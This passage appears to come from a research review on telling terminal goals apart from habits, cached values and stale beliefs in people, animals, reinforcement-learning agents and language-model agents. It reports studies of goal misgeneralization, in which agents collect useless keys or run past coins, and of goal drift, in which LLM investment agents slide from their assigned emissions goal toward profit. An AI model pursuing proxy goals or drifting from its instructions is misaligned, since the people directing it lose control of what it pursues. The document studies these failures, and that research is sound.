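Repainting the doors may not be enough, because a token agent could attach value to going left. *Credit assignment to state-independent task representations* (Shahar, Moran and colleagues, 2019) reports a similar effect in 769 people aged 14 to 24. Participants pressed a key to choose between pictures that appeared at random on the left or right of a screen, and only the picture affected the chance of reward. Yet after a reward, they were about 4 percent more likely to press the same key again, even when the next choice involved two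 different pictures. They had apparently attached some value to the key itself, though people who planned more did this less. An experimenter should therefore change the position of the doors as well as their appearance.

The experimenter can also compare making the prize worthless with closing the exchange. A planner that learns of either change and has no terminal interest in tokens stops, while an agent that stores where the door leads stops only when the prize is worthless. The other agents go left in both cases, so this comparison can't distinguish a terminal goal from a habit. Patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder have difficulty with both kinds of change. Vaghi, Cardinal and colleagues (2019) found in *Action-Outcome Knowledge Dissociates From Behavior in Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder Following Contingency Degradation* that patients' behaviour did not match their knowledge when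 an action lost its link to the reward.

Longer training should strengthen a habit. But with the numbers used so far, a habit persists after three rounds of practice and a cached value after two, so comparing brief with long training hardly distinguishes them. A cached value also lasts longer with more training. With feedback, the agent that has one stops after twelve useless tokens if it was trained for five rounds, nineteen if trained for twenty and twenty if trained for two hundred. In an agent that also plans, the cached value may take control only after long training, which would look just like a habit forming. If people come to love a means through long association, as Mill thought, a terminal goal would also grow with training. Several attempts to induce habits in people by overtraining have failed, so finding no effect of training doesn't rule out habit.

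Idle time to recompute helps mainly with stale values. If the agent's memory contains mostly failed swaps, replaying them lowers its estimate for the left door. The ignorant planner has only successful swaps to replay, so it learns nothing. Idle time shouldn't weaken a habit, and might strengthen it if imagining an action counts as practice. *Failure Modes of the Will* raises the possibility that the goal-directed system trains habits by internal repetition. Extra time at the moment of choice is a different test, because an agent that can plan could use it to override either a habit or a stale value.

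Finally, an experimenter with access to the agent's workings can silence the pathway through which seeing the doors triggers going left. An agent with a habit should then go right, as long as it has another system that tracks the current values, while the planner with the terminal goal should still go left.

An example from Schulz and Scheuber shows why such interventions are useful. Dogs that had received shocks they could not control later failed to escape shocks they could have ended. The dogs may have learned that their actions made no difference, or passivity may be the default response to prolonged shock, which animals with control learn to suppress. Both explanations fitted decades of experiments. Then Amat and colleagues silenced part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats ended their own shocks by turning a wheel. A day later, these rats were as passive as rats that had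 never had control. Only the default-passivity explanation predicted this result.

Silencing can mislead too. Rats seem to need a brain area called the infralimbic cortex to act on habits, but Gillan and Robbins note a proposal that this area chooses between habits and planning instead of storing habits. Suppose the token agent has a planner, a cached value and an arbiter that favours the cached value. Silencing the arbiter could put the planner in control and send the agent right, even though it never had a habit.

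The table lists what each agent does at the doors or with tokens. The agent sees results only in rows that mention learning from them.

| Test | Planner that doesn't know | Terminal goal | Habit from repetition | Reward-trained policy | Cached value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told that the exchange has closed | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
| Learns from useless tokens | Stops within a few rounds | Continues | Continues and strengthens | Fades, sometimes very slowly | Fades over tens of rounds |
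| Left door locked, button gives tokens | Presses the button at once | Presses the button at once | Ignores the button | Ignores the button | May learn to press by accident, then stops |
| New building, tokens behind a curtain | Looks for tokens | Looks for tokens | Stops | Stops unless the place looks familiar | Stops unless the place looks familiar |
| Learns that the prize is worthless | Stops | Continues | Continues | Continues | Continues |
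| Brief or long training | Persists after both | Persists after both, unless training creates the goal | Persists more after long training | Persists more after long training | Persists after both; if it also plans, mainly after long training |
| Idle time to replay failed swaps | Stops, because the replay includes the news | Continues | Continues | Continues unless training uses the replay | Fades |
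| Pathway from sight of doors to going left silenced | Continues | Continues | Stops | Stops if another system knows the values | Continues if the stored values still work |

### When learning is switched off, and when it changes the goal

A test with feedback is useful only if the agent can learn from the feedback. Many artificial agents can't, because their designers freeze the network's weights, the numbers set during training, before putting it to use. A frozen agent will keep going left however many useless tokens it gets, whether it has a habit, a stale value or a terminal goal, so feedback adds no information to the test.

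An agent built on a language model can be an exception. Its context, the text the model reads, may include a record of what the agent has done and what happened. The agent can learn from this record without any change to its weights, but a new conversation starts without the record unless the system saves notes and reloads them. Schulz and Scheuber therefore distinguish changes carried by the context from changes carried by the weights, which persist across conversations.

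Suppose a frozen planner can see only the last ten rounds. It goes left, fails to swap its token and concludes that the exchange has closed. It then goes right for ten rounds, until the failed swap drops out of the record, and goes left again. It keeps returning to the left door every eleven rounds because it forgets that the exchange closed, though an observer might suspect a habit. Putting a notice of the closure in the context at every choice would rule out forgetting as an explanation.

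If an agent stops pursuing a useless means under further training, it may still have had a terminal goal. Suppose an agent wants tokens for their own sake, and training gives it a reward of 0 for going left, toward the tokens, and 1 for going right. The updates weaken whatever led it to go left, which may include its interest in tokens. After enough rounds it goes right, just as an agent that had corrected a stale estimate would.

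The experimenter can test whether the change is specific to the doors by giving the trained agent a new button that produces tokens. If the agent now goes right but still presses the button, training has changed its response to the doors but not its interest in tokens. If it also ignores the button, training may have corrected a stale value or removed a terminal goal, and the agent's later behaviour may not show which.

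Networks can also lose abilities or dispositions simply from further training. To control for this, Schulz and Scheuber suggest training another copy for the same number of steps on neutral data. If that copy also stops pursuing tokens, the useless tokens were not the cause.

### A proposed devaluation experiment on machines

Schulz and Scheuber would use their experiment on two identical copies of an agent, one trained briefly and the other at length, to compare the two accounts of compulsive behaviour drawn from patients. Nobody has run this design, they say, so it offers predictions and no results. Those predictions are:

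| Account | Brief against long training | Knows which response earns which outcome | Cue-to-response pathway silenced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak goal-directed control | Persists about equally after both | Poorly | Still persists |
| Excess habit | Persists only after long training | Well | Stops persisting |

Schulz and Scheuber derived these predictions from published descriptions of the accounts and acknowledge that the interpretation is their own. They left out the account in which habits grow through repetition alone because it makes the same predictions here as the excess-habit account.

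A language model has learned from text that describes habits and devaluation experiments, so it might keep responding for a worthless outcome because it is imitating those descriptions. The proposal therefore includes a "told copy", which is the same model before the experimental training. It reads an account of the training history and then takes the test. If it also persists, a description is enough to produce the behaviour, and the experimenters can't conclude that the training created a habit. If it doesn't, the training probably did something that a description doesn't. The experimenters must first check on a separate task that the model can use such a description, since a small model might ignore it.

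The told copy is an imperfect control, because reading about a history may not affect a model in the way that training does. Schulz and Scheuber therefore also want language models from other developers to predict the behavioural results in advance. If those models can predict persistence after long training just from what people have written about habits, persistence shouldn't count in favour of the excess-habit account. Silencing a pathway gives stronger evidence, because it changes the network but not the input, so the text can't explain the difference. But it requires a network with separate goal-directed and habit components, which current designs rarely have. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies of psychiatric states in machines, and none of those on text-trained machines had used a told copy or an advance prediction.

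The proposal's table has no row for a terminal goal. An agent that wants the outcome for its own sake should persist after both brief and long training, know which response earns which outcome, and persist after silencing. Neither account in the table predicts that combination, so the experiment could detect a terminal goal. However, a planner with an outdated stored value for the outcome would produce the same three results. A phase in which the agent learns from feedback would help to distinguish the two, provided that the updates don't also change its goals.

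### How a habit can imitate planning

All these tests treat a quick, sensible response to change as a sign of planning. But an agent may respond sensibly because it has learned a rule for that kind of change. Akam, Costa and Dayan (2015), in *Simple Plans or Sophisticated Habits?*, showed this by simulating agents in a two-stage game like the one Gillan and colleagues used to identify planners.

An agent chooses between option A, which usually leads to place a, and option B, which usually leads to place b. If it chooses A but ends up at b and finds a reward there, researchers take a switch to B on the next choice as a sign of planning, because B is more likely to lead back to b. An agent that merely repeats rewarded choices would choose A again.

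Planning brings little benefit in the original game. In the simulations, a planner won 55.7 percent of rounds and an agent that repeated rewarded choices won 55.8 percent. Akam and colleagues therefore simplified the game, as researchers working with animals were likely to do, to make planning more useful. In the simplified game, the usual route occurred 80 percent of the time. One place gave a reward 80 percent of the time and the other 20 percent, and these probabilities swapped every 50 rounds. The planner then won 64.9 percent of rounds and the repeating agent 59.4 percent.

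The simpler game also made it easier to mistake other agents for planners. Even the repeating agent now showed the planner's pattern in the usual analysis. An option that an agent already strongly prefers is more likely to be the correct one, and correct choices more often lead to a reward by the usual route or to no reward by the unusual one. A planner repeats its choice after these same events, so the repeating agent seems to take the route into account when it is only continuing to choose what it already preferred. Adding a term for repeating correct choices to the analysis removed this false pattern.

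A fixed rule was harder to detect. Akam and colleagues simulated an agent that treated the last result as a cue:

- After a reward in a, choose A; after no reward in a, choose B.
- After a reward in b, choose B; after no reward in b, choose A.

This agent never predicts where A or B will lead. Once it has learned its rule from reward, it needs no new values when the payoffs swap. It wins more often than the repeating agent and passes the usual test for planning, even with the corrected analysis. But it considers only the last round, whereas a planner's choices reflect several earlier rounds.

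Another agent kept a running estimate of whether a or b was the better place and used a fixed rule to turn that estimate into a choice. Its behaviour looked very similar to the planner's, and it won about as often. Akam and colleagues could tell them apart only by fitting detailed models to their choices, using ten simulated sessions of 10,000 rounds for each agent. A real experiment would usually have far less data, and real subjects may mix strategies.

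Such rules work because the game keeps repeating and has only two relevant situations, each with one best response, so an agent can learn the two responses and stop planning. The token task is simple in the same way. Suppose the exchange has opened and closed many times, and a lamp by the doors is green when the exchange is open and red when it is closed. An agent could learn to go left on green and right on red. It would then stop taking tokens as soon as the exchange closed, without predicting anything about tokens or prizes.

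To identify this agent, the experimenter could leave the lamp green and let the agent learn elsewhere that the prize has become worthless. A planner would go right, while the agent with the lamp rule would go left. For the two-stage game, Akam and colleagues suggest changing the routes as well as the rewards, so that A sometimes becomes the usual way to b. A planner can adapt by relearning the routes, but the simple rules stop working. Akam and colleagues also suggest limiting training, although that leaves less data, or using recordings of brain activity to help identify the strategy.

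They doubt that such rules explain most human results. People usually play about 200 rounds after learning how the game works, as in the coin experiment, which gives them little chance to discover a rule. Animals and artificial agents may practise for much longer. An experimenter who runs the same devaluation test thousands of times on an agent that is still learning, and rewards it for correct responses, may train it to pass.

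## Experiments on reinforcement-learning agents

In a simulation, the experimenter can set the reward function, switch learning off during a test, and put the agent anywhere. Researchers have used this control to run devaluation tests on programs that learn a model of their environment and plan with it, and several of the best-known programs failed.

### A devaluation test for machines

In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues introduced the Local Change Adaptation (LoCA) test. The agent moves through an environment with two end states, T1 and T2, on opposite sides. Reaching either one ends the round and pays a reward, and nothing else pays anything. The test has three phases:

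1. T1 pays 4 and T2 pays 2. The agent trains until its estimates have settled.
2. T1 now pays 1, while T2 still pays 2. The agent starts every round in a small zone around T1 that it can't leave, so it sees the new reward at T1 and nothing of the rest of the environment.
3. The agent starts from all over the environment again and keeps learning. At regular intervals the experimenters switch learning off, start the agent about midway between T1 and T2, and count how often it reaches T2 in time.

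The first two phases match the first two steps of the rat experiments. T1 takes the place of the pellets, and the closed zone that of the sessions in which the rats fell ill away from the lever. The first check in Phase 3 is a test without feedback. An agent that heads for T2 straight away must have combined what it learned in Phase 1 about where its moves lead with what it learned in Phase 2 about the drop in T1's value. Later checks measure relearning, because the agent trains between them.

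After a change at one end of the environment, the agent should behave differently almost everywhere. The simplest version is a grid 25 squares long and 4 wide, where each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 3 percent, so a reward 23 steps away is worth about half as much as an immediate one. In Phase 1 the agent should therefore head for T1 unless T1 is at least 23 steps further away than T2, which is the case for almost no square. After the change, by the same calculation, it should head for T2 from almost every square.

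The LoCA regret is the number of training steps in Phase 3, with each step weighted by the share of test runs that fail at that point. A planner that kept a full table of what each move does, and recalculated all its values before each choice, scored 0. It also scored 0 when it learned a tenth as fast, and when an irrelevant variable made its environment five times larger, so slow learning alone doesn't raise the score. Q-learning, a standard method that caches a value for each action, scored about 39,500 steps.

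Planners that use multi-step models have a subtler flaw and also did badly. These models predict where the agent will be several steps after an action, assuming that it behaves as usual in between. An agent with a one-step model, which needs no such assumption, scored about 1,700 (lower is better). The score was about 24,900 with a two-step model and about 34,800 with a five-step model, the latter not much better than Q-learning. By the end of Phase 1 the agent usually heads for T1, and the longer predictions carry that behaviour into its planning. The successor representation has the same weakness.

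Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero, a program that had set records on Atari games by searching ahead with a learned model, on Mountain Car, in which a cart with a weak engine has to get up a hill. T1 was the top of the hill, and T2 was standing almost still at the bottom. In its best setting MuZero scored about 2,200 steps, against 7,300 for Sarsa, another method that caches values. This suggests that MuZero plans, but imperfectly.

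Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*, accepted that a score of 0 shows that an agent adapted before Phase 3, but rejected the view that, among other scores, a lower one means more planning. Any agent can relearn once it is free to visit the whole environment, and better exploration or a better way of representing what it sees will speed this up without any planning. They therefore tested agents during Phase 2 from starting points all over the environment, with learning switched off for the tests, and compared the reward with the best possible.

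### Planners that failed

Wan and colleagues compared three planners that differed in small details. All three learned a table of what each move does and used it to update one stored value after every step. The first picked the state to update at random from the whole grid, the second always updated the state it was in, and the third picked at random but used a two-step model. They did about equally well in Phase 1, but only the first switched to T2 in Phase 2.

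The other two did worse than Sarsa, which has no model. Sarsa kept going to T1 and collected the reward of 1, while the failed planners mostly moved back and forth and collected nothing. The second planner's rule suggests why. In Phase 2 it updates values only inside the closed zone. Just outside the zone, it calculates that one more step leads to a state of low value, so it turns back to a neighbouring state, whose stored value is still high because it used to be close to a reward of 4. From there the best neighbour is the state it has just left, so it goes back. An agent that wanted T1 for its own sake would have entered the zone.

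All three planners switched to T2 in Phase 3, when they could learn from the whole grid, so none of them had a fixed attachment to T1. The second planner's model was also correct, since the planner had seen the new reward many times, but its stored values were out of date.

Wan and colleagues went on to PlaNet and DreamerV2, which learn a neural-network model from images. The task was to move the tip of a jointed arm to one of two targets. Neither program adapted. Both train their models on samples drawn from a replay buffer, a store of past experience, and the experimenters tried keeping the old contents and clearing them at the change. With the old contents, DreamerV2's model overestimated the reward at T1. After clearing, it had the new reward right and the rest of the environment wrong. Together with the earlier results, this gave four ways for a planner to fail, and each has a counterpart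 in the token agent:

- The planner updates stored values only for the state it is in. The token agent learns at the exchange that a token is now worthless, but doesn't update its value for the left door.
- The model assumes the old policy. The agent predicts that it will end up at the exchange because it always has.
- Old experience outweighs new, as when the token agent replays too many successful swaps.
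- The network forgets whatever it hasn't seen lately. The agent knows that the exchange has closed, but it has lost its estimate of what the right door pays.

Forgetting the alternative is a cause of persistence that the earlier tests don't cover. An agent that has forgotten it may go left even though it correctly assigns tokens a low value, because it has no record of anything better. Raising the payment behind the right door wouldn't change its choice until it saw that payment, but seeing it once might be enough. An experimenter should therefore check the agent's beliefs about both the alternative and the means.

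One program in the study did adapt, a version of Dyna, which is a method in which an agent learns partly from experience and partly from steps simulated in its own model. This version used a linear model in which learning about one state affects predictions for only a few others, so new learning erased little of what it had already learned. It also planned from states like the ones it had recently visited. The original version of the method, which planned from artificial states, failed. A neural-network version also failed, even with the best settings Wan and colleagues could find. With longer training in Phase 2, its model lost all information about the reward at T2.

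### Forgetting only what is out of date

When rewards change in one part of an environment, a large replay buffer keeps outdated samples, but a small one loses experience from the rest of the environment. In *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes*, Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues (2023) changed which sample a full buffer deletes. Instead of dropping the oldest sample overall, their buffer drops the oldest one near the new sample. New experience near terminal state T1 therefore replaces old experience there, while keeping the experience near terminal state T2.

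The program has to identify which states are neighbours. At the start of training it takes random actions, and a network learns to give similar codes to states that are one action apart and different codes to the rest. The codes then stay fixed, and the program treats two states as neighbours if their codes are close enough.

With this buffer, a neural-network version of Dyna adapted on Mountain Car and in a small grid world presented as images. It did not adapt with an ordinary buffer of any size. On Mountain Car, the new buffer ended up with about 30,000 samples, while the best ordinary one held 4.5 million. In the grid world, agents with the two largest ordinary buffers reached nearly the best possible reward for a while in Phase 2, and a single test at that point would have classed them as planners. They then got worse, because the mixture of old and new samples had happened to be about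 right only until the samples of T2 ran out.

PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of experience, so Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues kept the sequences and blanked out the outdated rewards. The model could then keep using old experience to learn how the arm moves, without learning T1's old reward. Both programs adapted. A map of DreamerV2's reward predictions shows what had gone wrong before. With a large ordinary buffer, it predicted a reward of about 2.5 at T1, where the true reward was 1. Given that mistake, going to T1 was the right choice, since the reward at T2 was 2. With a small ordinary buffer, it predicted about 1 at T1 but had forgotten the reward at T2. With local forgetting, it predicted about 1 at T1 and kept its estimate for T2.

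Researchers can't read out a rat's estimate of a pellet's value in this way. DreamerV2 with the large buffer persisted because of a false belief, like an agent that hasn't fully learned that the exchange has closed. Wan and colleagues' second planner had the true reward in its model but kept going toward T1 because its values were stale. An observer who saw only their behavior would see two planners that failed to adapt.

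Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024), in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*, made two harder versions of the test. One adds random variation to every reward, so a single low reward at T1 no longer proves that anything has changed. The other also makes the zone around T1 slippery in Phase 2, with a 20 percent chance of slipping. Their agent groups states by reward and learns a separate model for each group. When it meets a reward that doesn't fit, it identifies the state's group, discards that group's old data and retrains only that model. It adapted in the original test and both new versions, and did so faster than agents with local forgetting. Keeping fully separate models took three times the memory and running time, but a version that shared most of one network needed about as much of both as an ordinary agent.

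In every run, the agent found three groups: T1, T2 and everything else. Grouping by reward suits an environment with two sources of reward but may suit a richer one less well. The tests also barely cover cases where the means stops leading to its end, as it does when the exchange closes. Even with a slippery zone, an agent that enters the zone still ends up at T1, so the means still leads to its end, but the end has lost value. Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues note that their fixed codes for neighbouring states would need updating if routes changed, because two states that were one action apart might no longer be.

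The October 2026 review *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* similarly concludes that an agent needs to revise outdated predictions without losing those that still hold. The LoCA results show that learning a model and searching with it don't guarantee this. The review also calls the test narrow because it changes one reward in one place and starts the agent afresh each round.

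### More keys than chests

The LoCA agents failed to switch from one goal to another. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes an agent that collects more keys than it can use. The agent moves through mazes that contain keys and chests. It picks up a key by touching it, and if it has a key when it touches a chest, the chest opens and the key is used up. It is rewarded only for opening chests, so keys are only a means to the reward.

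The agent trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys and was tested in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before it opened the remaining chests, although the spare keys were useless and fetching them delayed the reward. Learning was off during the test, and the agent had never seen a test maze before.

Training gave the agent little reason not to collect every key, because when chests outnumber keys, every key opens a chest. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses the same kind of maze and defines the rival goal as a reward for keys as well as chests. In most mazes with 3 keys and 10 chests, the best policies for the two goals are nearly the same, since an agent rewarded for keys still goes on to open chests. In most mazes with 10 keys and 3 chests, the policies differ, because the agent rewarded for keys makes long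 detours for the seven extra keys. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1 percent and the detours delay the chests by 60 steps, the three chests are worth only 55 percent as much.

The simplest reading is that the agent has come to want keys, and Langosco and colleagues list the case under instrumental goals that an agent has learned as objectives. But each of the other readings can also explain it:

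- An agent that doesn't know better might plan to open chests and assume that every key will open one, as every key always has. The test would be to let it see keys left over in a few mazes and learn from them.
- A habit in the strict sense is unlikely. Every maze was new, so no fixed series of turns would reach the keys.
- A stored policy might say "if there is a key, go to it". The network had no memory from one step to the next and received only the current picture, so a mapping from pictures to moves is all that it certainly had.
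- A cached value would make each key look as good as the chest it used to open. The training method did learn value estimates, but in a separate part of the network, the critic, and the part that chose the moves didn't consult them.

Langosco and colleagues found evidence on the last point in another game, where a coin always lay at the right-hand end during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. The part of the agent that chose moves had learned to go right, while the critic had learned to value a location. An experimenter therefore could not have learned what the agent was pursuing from the critic's estimates.

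They propose a formal test of whether an agent is pursuing a goal at all. Write τ for a recorded path through the maze. One hypothesis is that the path came from an agent pursuing some reward function R, and the other is that it came from a "device", a fixed policy d that aims at nothing. Each hypothesis gives the path a probability:

p_agent(τ) = Σ p(τ | R) × η(R), summed over reward functions,

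p_device(τ) = Σ p(τ | d) × η(d), summed over policies,

where η is how probable each reward function or policy was beforehand. The agent has misgeneralised its goal if it earns little reward in the new environment and the first probability is higher on average. This avoids the trivial result that every policy maximises some reward function, because a reward function made up to fit one policy starts with a low probability. But the verdict then depends on η. Someone who finds "go to any key" a likely rule in advance will count the key collector as a device, and someone who finds a liking for keys more likely will count it as an agent. Langosco and colleagues applied the definition only in a small grid world, because the calculation is usually impossible for a neural network.

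The experimenters could have run more telling tests, such as mazes with keys and no chests. An agent that likes keys or follows the stored rule should still collect them, whereas a planner that wants only chests should stop. To separate the liking from the rule, they could have put a key behind a wall that opens only when the agent pushes a block. The rule covers only keys that the agent can walk to, but an agent that wants keys and can plan should push the block, once it has learned in some other task what blocks do. A network like this one would probably fail, but that would leave the question open, since it may be unable to plan for anything.

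*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes a second case of over-collecting. An agent gathers apples in a place with monsters and can pick up shields, which destroy a monster on contact. One agent trained on 25-step episodes and another on 200-step episodes. When both ran for 200 steps, the first collected more shields and fewer apples than the second. Its training episodes always ended with a monster left, so it had never learned that shields are useless without monsters. It did shift somewhat toward apples, so its behaviour wasn't completely fixed. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had met situations without monsters and behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

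Variety during training had a similar effect in the coin game. Putting the coin in a random place in just 2 percent of training levels made the agent much more likely to go for the coin. This result is useful to designers but doesn't identify the mechanism, because variety would correct the behavior whether the cause was a false belief, a crude rule or a liking for the wrong thing.

### Goals that outlast their training

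Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an agent pursues after its training goal has changed. Their agents moved through small mazes to reach an object with a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross. The reward was 1 for reaching it and −0.1 for every other step. Brown and Young trained one agent on each of the 12 possible goals, then trained 8 copies of each agent, each on a different further goal. This gave 12 agents with one stage of training and 96 with two. Each stage lasted 3 million steps.

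They then put two objects in a maze and let the agent go to either. They did this 100 times for each of 276 pairs, including colours and shapes that no agent had seen in training. The agents had not been trained to choose between two objects, so their choices could have been erratic.

To find out, Brown and Young gave every object a score for each agent and assumed that the probability of choosing A over B is

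1 / (1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Under this scoring, odds multiply, so an agent that prefers A to B by 3 to 1 and B to C by 2 to 1 should prefer A to C by 6 to 1. The scores were fitted to three quarters of the pairs and correctly predicted the favoured object in 89.73 percent of the rest. That figure covers a larger set of 298 agents, some of which had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze, and leaves out pairs where the agent had almost no preference.

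Old goals persisted in the original 108 agents. An agent trained first on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still favoured blue things and diamonds, as well as crosses. Features that appeared only in the first goal scored much higher after the second stage than they did in agents never trained on them. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened that feature and the agent learned little about the new feature. For example, an agent trained on a red diamond and then on a red cross valued red more, and crosses much less, than an agent trained only on the red cross.

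Their model of how scores change explains both results. Each feature has a weight, an object's score is the sum of its weights, and training raises the weights of the current goal until the sum reaches a set level. A simplified version, in which every feature counts equally and starts at 0, shows the pattern. Let the level be 1.4, close to what they fitted:

| Training | Blue | Red | Diamond | Cross |
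|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue diamond | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Blue diamond, then red cross | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Red diamond | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0 | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |

In the second row, the blue diamond still scores 1.4 because the second stage doesn't change the value of blue or diamond. In the last row, the red cross starts at 0.7 and needs another 0.7, which is split equally between red and cross. The red diamond now scores 1.75 and the red cross 1.4, so in this simplified version the agent prefers its old goal to the one it has just trained on.

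The first stage matters in the full model too. A version that used the whole training history correctly predicted the preferred object 87.71 percent of the time, compared with 77.28 percent for one that used only the last goal. Ignoring the order of the stages lowered accuracy only slightly, to 87.10 percent. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one kind of network, so agents with another network might value colours more and shapes less.

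The old goal never appeared during the second stage, so none of these 108 agents could go to a blue diamond and find that it no longer gave a reward. They therefore had no reason to lower its score. A cached value, a stored rule and the belief of a planner that had received no new information would all last equally long under these conditions. The blue diamond was also not a means to anything else in the maze, so the experiment is evidence about how long a trained pursuit lasts, not about whether a means has become an end.

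A better test would leave the old goal in the second-stage mazes and give no reward for it. In Brown and Young's equations, training lowers a worthless object's weights in proportion to how often the agent goes to it. The old goal's score should therefore fall quickly at first and more slowly as visits become rare. If the score settled well above that of objects the agent had never pursued, even though the agent still visited the old goal often enough to learn, a lasting liking for it would be more plausible.

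Coherent choices don't show a terminal goal by themselves. A network with no goals, in which each object in the picture pulls the agent's moves toward it, some more strongly than others, would also make choices that fit a set of scores very well. Coherence does rule out a policy that treats each pair as a separate case and might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The scores were also a real prediction, since Brown and Young fitted them on some choices and tested them on others. But in every choice, the agent saw two objects in a small maze and walked to one. Scores that also predicted how far it would walk for a blue diamond, or whether it would learn an unfamiliar way to get one, would be much better evidence that it wants blue diamonds.

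### Planning without a model

In all these cases, the training method is not a reliable guide to the mechanism. MuZero and DreamerV2 are counterexamples to the claim that an agent trained to search with a model plans, and Wang and colleagues supplied a counterexample to the claim that an agent trained directly on reward has a stored policy.

*Learning to reinforcement learn* (2016) trained a recurrent network, whose internal activity carries over from each step to the next, so it can keep track of what has happened. The training method learned from reward without a model of the environment, and the network practised on many versions of a task with the same structure but different payoffs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning and its Neuroscientific Implications* (2020), slow changes to the connection weights shape the network's activity until that activity can adapt to a new version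 of the task without further changes to the weights.

One of the tasks was a version of the two-stage game that psychologists use to identify planners, changed to reward planning more than the original does. The network showed the pattern expected of a planner. Wang and colleagues concluded that, if judged by the standards of neuroscience, training without a model had produced model-based behaviour. *Been There, Done That* (2018), a follow-up on networks with a memory for past episodes, calls the result remarkable for this reason.

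The condition matters because Akam and colleagues' simulated agents passed the same analysis using a fixed rule, without any prediction. Wang and colleagues' network had also practised the game at length, which is when such rules work well. It may have learned something that works like a map of the game, or only a rule that responds well to the changes it practised on. Changing the routes, as Akam and colleagues suggest, would help to show which it learned, as long as the routes had stayed fixed in training.

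The same effect may occur in brains. *An introduction to reinforcement learning for neuroscience* (2023) reports a study of reversal learning, in which the better and worse options swap. Improvement from one session to the next depended on changes to connections in the orbitofrontal cortex, while adjustment within a session depended on ongoing activity there.

Frozen weights therefore don't guarantee that the token agent will persist. Suppose a recurrent network trains on thousands of episodes, and in each the exchange closes at an unpredictable time. It will learn to go right after a failed swap or two, since that earns the most. It will still do so with its weights frozen, and to an observer it would appear to update its beliefs. Clearing its internal activity should send it back to the left door, because the closure was recorded only in that activity. If the exchange never closed during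 training, the same kind of network may keep going left however many swaps fail.

How an agent was trained therefore doesn't determine its column in the table of predictions. A network trained purely on reward may belong under "Reward-trained policy", or it may respond to a closure like the planner that needs only one or two failed swaps. Its response also depends on which changes its training included, so the experimenter has to test it with one that was left out, as with the agent that followed the lamp.

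## Experiments on language-model agents

A language model is a neural network that continues a text. An agent built on one acts by writing commands. An ordinary program runs these commands and adds the results to the text. The agent can learn from this text even when its weights are frozen, so when it keeps pursuing a useless means, the cause may lie in the weights or in the text.

Starting a fresh conversation shows whether an agent persists because of its earlier choices or because of its weights or instructions. Suppose a language-model agent has taken the left door fifty times, reads a notice that the exchange has closed, and goes left again. The experimenter opens a new conversation with the same model, rules and notice, but leaves out the fifty rounds. If the agent now goes right, the record of its earlier choices was causing it to go left. If it still goes left, the cause is in the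 weights or the wording of the rules, and rewriting the rules will show which. The new conversation must include the notice, or the agent may go left only because it doesn't know the exchange has closed.

The experimenter can also give the record of the fifty rounds to a model that didn't play them. If that model goes left with the record and right without it, the record is causing it to go left. The weights still matter because they determine how readily a model copies what it reads, so two models may treat the same record differently. Persistence that depends on the record can't show that the model has a lasting terminal goal, though the agent may act as if it had one until the conversation ends.

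### Returning from a temporary goal

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, studied this in a simulated investment firm. The agent's system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the conversation, told it to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies in its portfolio. It first had to buy the most profitable stocks until the firm managed $5 billion, because a firm of that size could make large environmental investments. It then had to switch to low-emission stocks at once and sell the high-emission ones. Profit was a means to lower emissions, and it stopped serving that end when the firm reached $5 billion. The agent had to look up the firm's size with a tool to know when this happened.

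The temporary phase lasted between 2 and 64 steps, each representing a quarter of trading, and the experimenters then scored the next ten steps. They tested four models from 2024: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini. One score subtracted the share of the budget that the agent put into low-emission stocks from the share in a baseline run, where it had the low-emission goal from the start and no earlier record. A share of 80 percent in the baseline and 60 percent after the temporary phase gave a score of 0.2. The baseline works much like a fresh conversation, so a general tendency in the weights to buy profitable stocks would affect both runs and largely cancel out. A second score measured how many high-emission stocks the agent had failed to sell.

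All four models drifted further from their assigned goal after longer temporary phases. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never drifted in its purchases in 240 runs, half of which included emails and news articles pressing for profit. Even after 64 steps, or about 86,000 tokens, its only lapse was leaving a few old stocks unsold. Claude 3.5 Haiku also bought almost only the right stocks, but it sold fewer of the old ones as the temporary phase got longer.

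Failing to sell is weaker evidence of persistence than continuing to buy. A token agent that goes right but never throws away its old tokens isn't pursuing tokens. For each model and phase length, all twenty runs also continued from the same recorded temporary phase, so one unusual record could have affected all twenty.

Arike and colleagues then tested why the agents drifted. In one test they replaced the temporary phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one piece of text. Drift was much lower in almost every case, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. In another test they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's outputs and its tools' results with random strings. An agent that copies its own past behaviour should then write nonsense instead of trading. The more of these random examples the record contained, the worse the agents followed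 their goal.

Random strings had never brought the agent any reward, so a cached value can't explain why it would copy them. Copying them is more like a habit that grows through repetition, except that the repetitions are in the text. The test shows that these models can copy their records, but it doesn't show that copying caused the drift in the trading runs. Models that drifted more in the original experiment tended to do worse on this test, but most of the correlations were not statistically significant. Arike and colleagues call this evidence only suggestive, although they conclude that repeating patterns is the main mechanism of drift.

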